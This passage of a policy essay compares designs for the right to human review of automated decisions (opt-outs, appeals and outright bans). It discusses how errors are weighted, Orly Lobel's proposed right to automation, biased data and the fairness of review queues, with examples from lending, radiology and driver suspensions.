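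But the total gives both kinds of mistake equal weight. If wrongly refusing someone a benefit is three times as bad as wrongly granting it, the weighted total is 300 for the software alone, 219 when reviewers check appeals and 210 when they check everything. So people who agree about how well reviewers perform can still disagree about the right to human review if they weigh the two mistakes differently.

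Orly Lobel, in *The Law of AI for Good* (2023), argued that policymakers compare AI with perfection when they should compare it with the people it would replace. She proposed a right to an automated decision alongside the right to a human one, and a right to datasets that are complete, to balance the right to privacy. Some evidence supports her. Radiologists with AI found more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it, and borrowers were less likely to default on loans made by the American car lender's software than on those made by its underwriters. But the underwriters did better than the software during the pandemic, when past loans had become a poor guide to new ones. A right to automation would help people who face slow or prejudiced officials, if the software is better for people like them.

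Lobel's argument for complete data conflicts with opt-outs more than her argument for automation does. A person can refuse an automated decision and still let the organisation learn from their record. Laws that separate refusing the decision from refusing the use of data, as Article 22 and the right to object do, let people have a human decision without necessarily making the software worse for others.

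### What each design does to everyone else

Letting people opt out before a decision can leave gaps in the data. The software never assesses those who refuse it, so an auditor who checks its decisions for bias sees only the people who accepted it. Appeals leave no such gap, because the software has already assessed everyone. Reversals also reveal mistakes that may affect other people. If a reviewer restores 40 drivers whom the software suspended during the same road closure, the company can correct the software for the drivers who never appealed.

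A lender may also suspect that an applicant who refuses an automated decision in advance has something to hide, just as it may draw conclusions from withheld bank records. An appeal gives the lender less to infer, because it has already seen the application. If automated decisions are banned, nobody has to ask for a human, so there is no request to draw conclusions from.

The designs also produce different queues for human review. The number of opt-outs depends on publicity and can jump in a month, as it did with NHS records. The number of appeals depends on how many people the software rejects, which a company can predict when it changes a threshold. People who opt out are waiting for a first decision, while people who appeal have already lost something. A two-week wait is an inconvenience for someone applying for a credit card but may cost a suspended driver half a month's income. A law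 could reduce the harm by delaying the decision's effect until the review, but this would also let drivers who did commit fraud keep working.

A ban creates the most human work, because staff must handle every case outside the exceptions. It also spreads the burden most evenly, since no one has to wait longer or pay more for refusing an automated decision. But everyone loses whatever the software did better. If staff numbers don't rise to match the work, a ban encourages token human review, which leaves people with the automated decision and no way to refuse it.

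Appeals reduce the two-tier problem at the start, because everyone goes through the same first process, but they may recreate it later. People with time, good written English and experience of officials are more likely to appeal and to win, so software that makes the same number of errors for rich and poor applicants could still leave more errors uncorrected for the poor. Opt-outs have a similar bias, because less informed people are less likely to refuse an AI decision. California requires businesses to describe the alternative, which could narrow that gap if they write notices that people read.

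Appeals also correct only the errors that go against the person being judged. A borrower whom the software wrongly approved has no reason to complain, so the lender bears the loss and passes it on in its prices. Even people harmed by an error can't challenge it if they don't know about it, as when software wrongly clears the mammogram of a woman with cancer. For decisions like hers, a right to human review afterwards is worth little. More useful protections are the right to choose a human beforehand and a regulator who checks how often the software is wrong.
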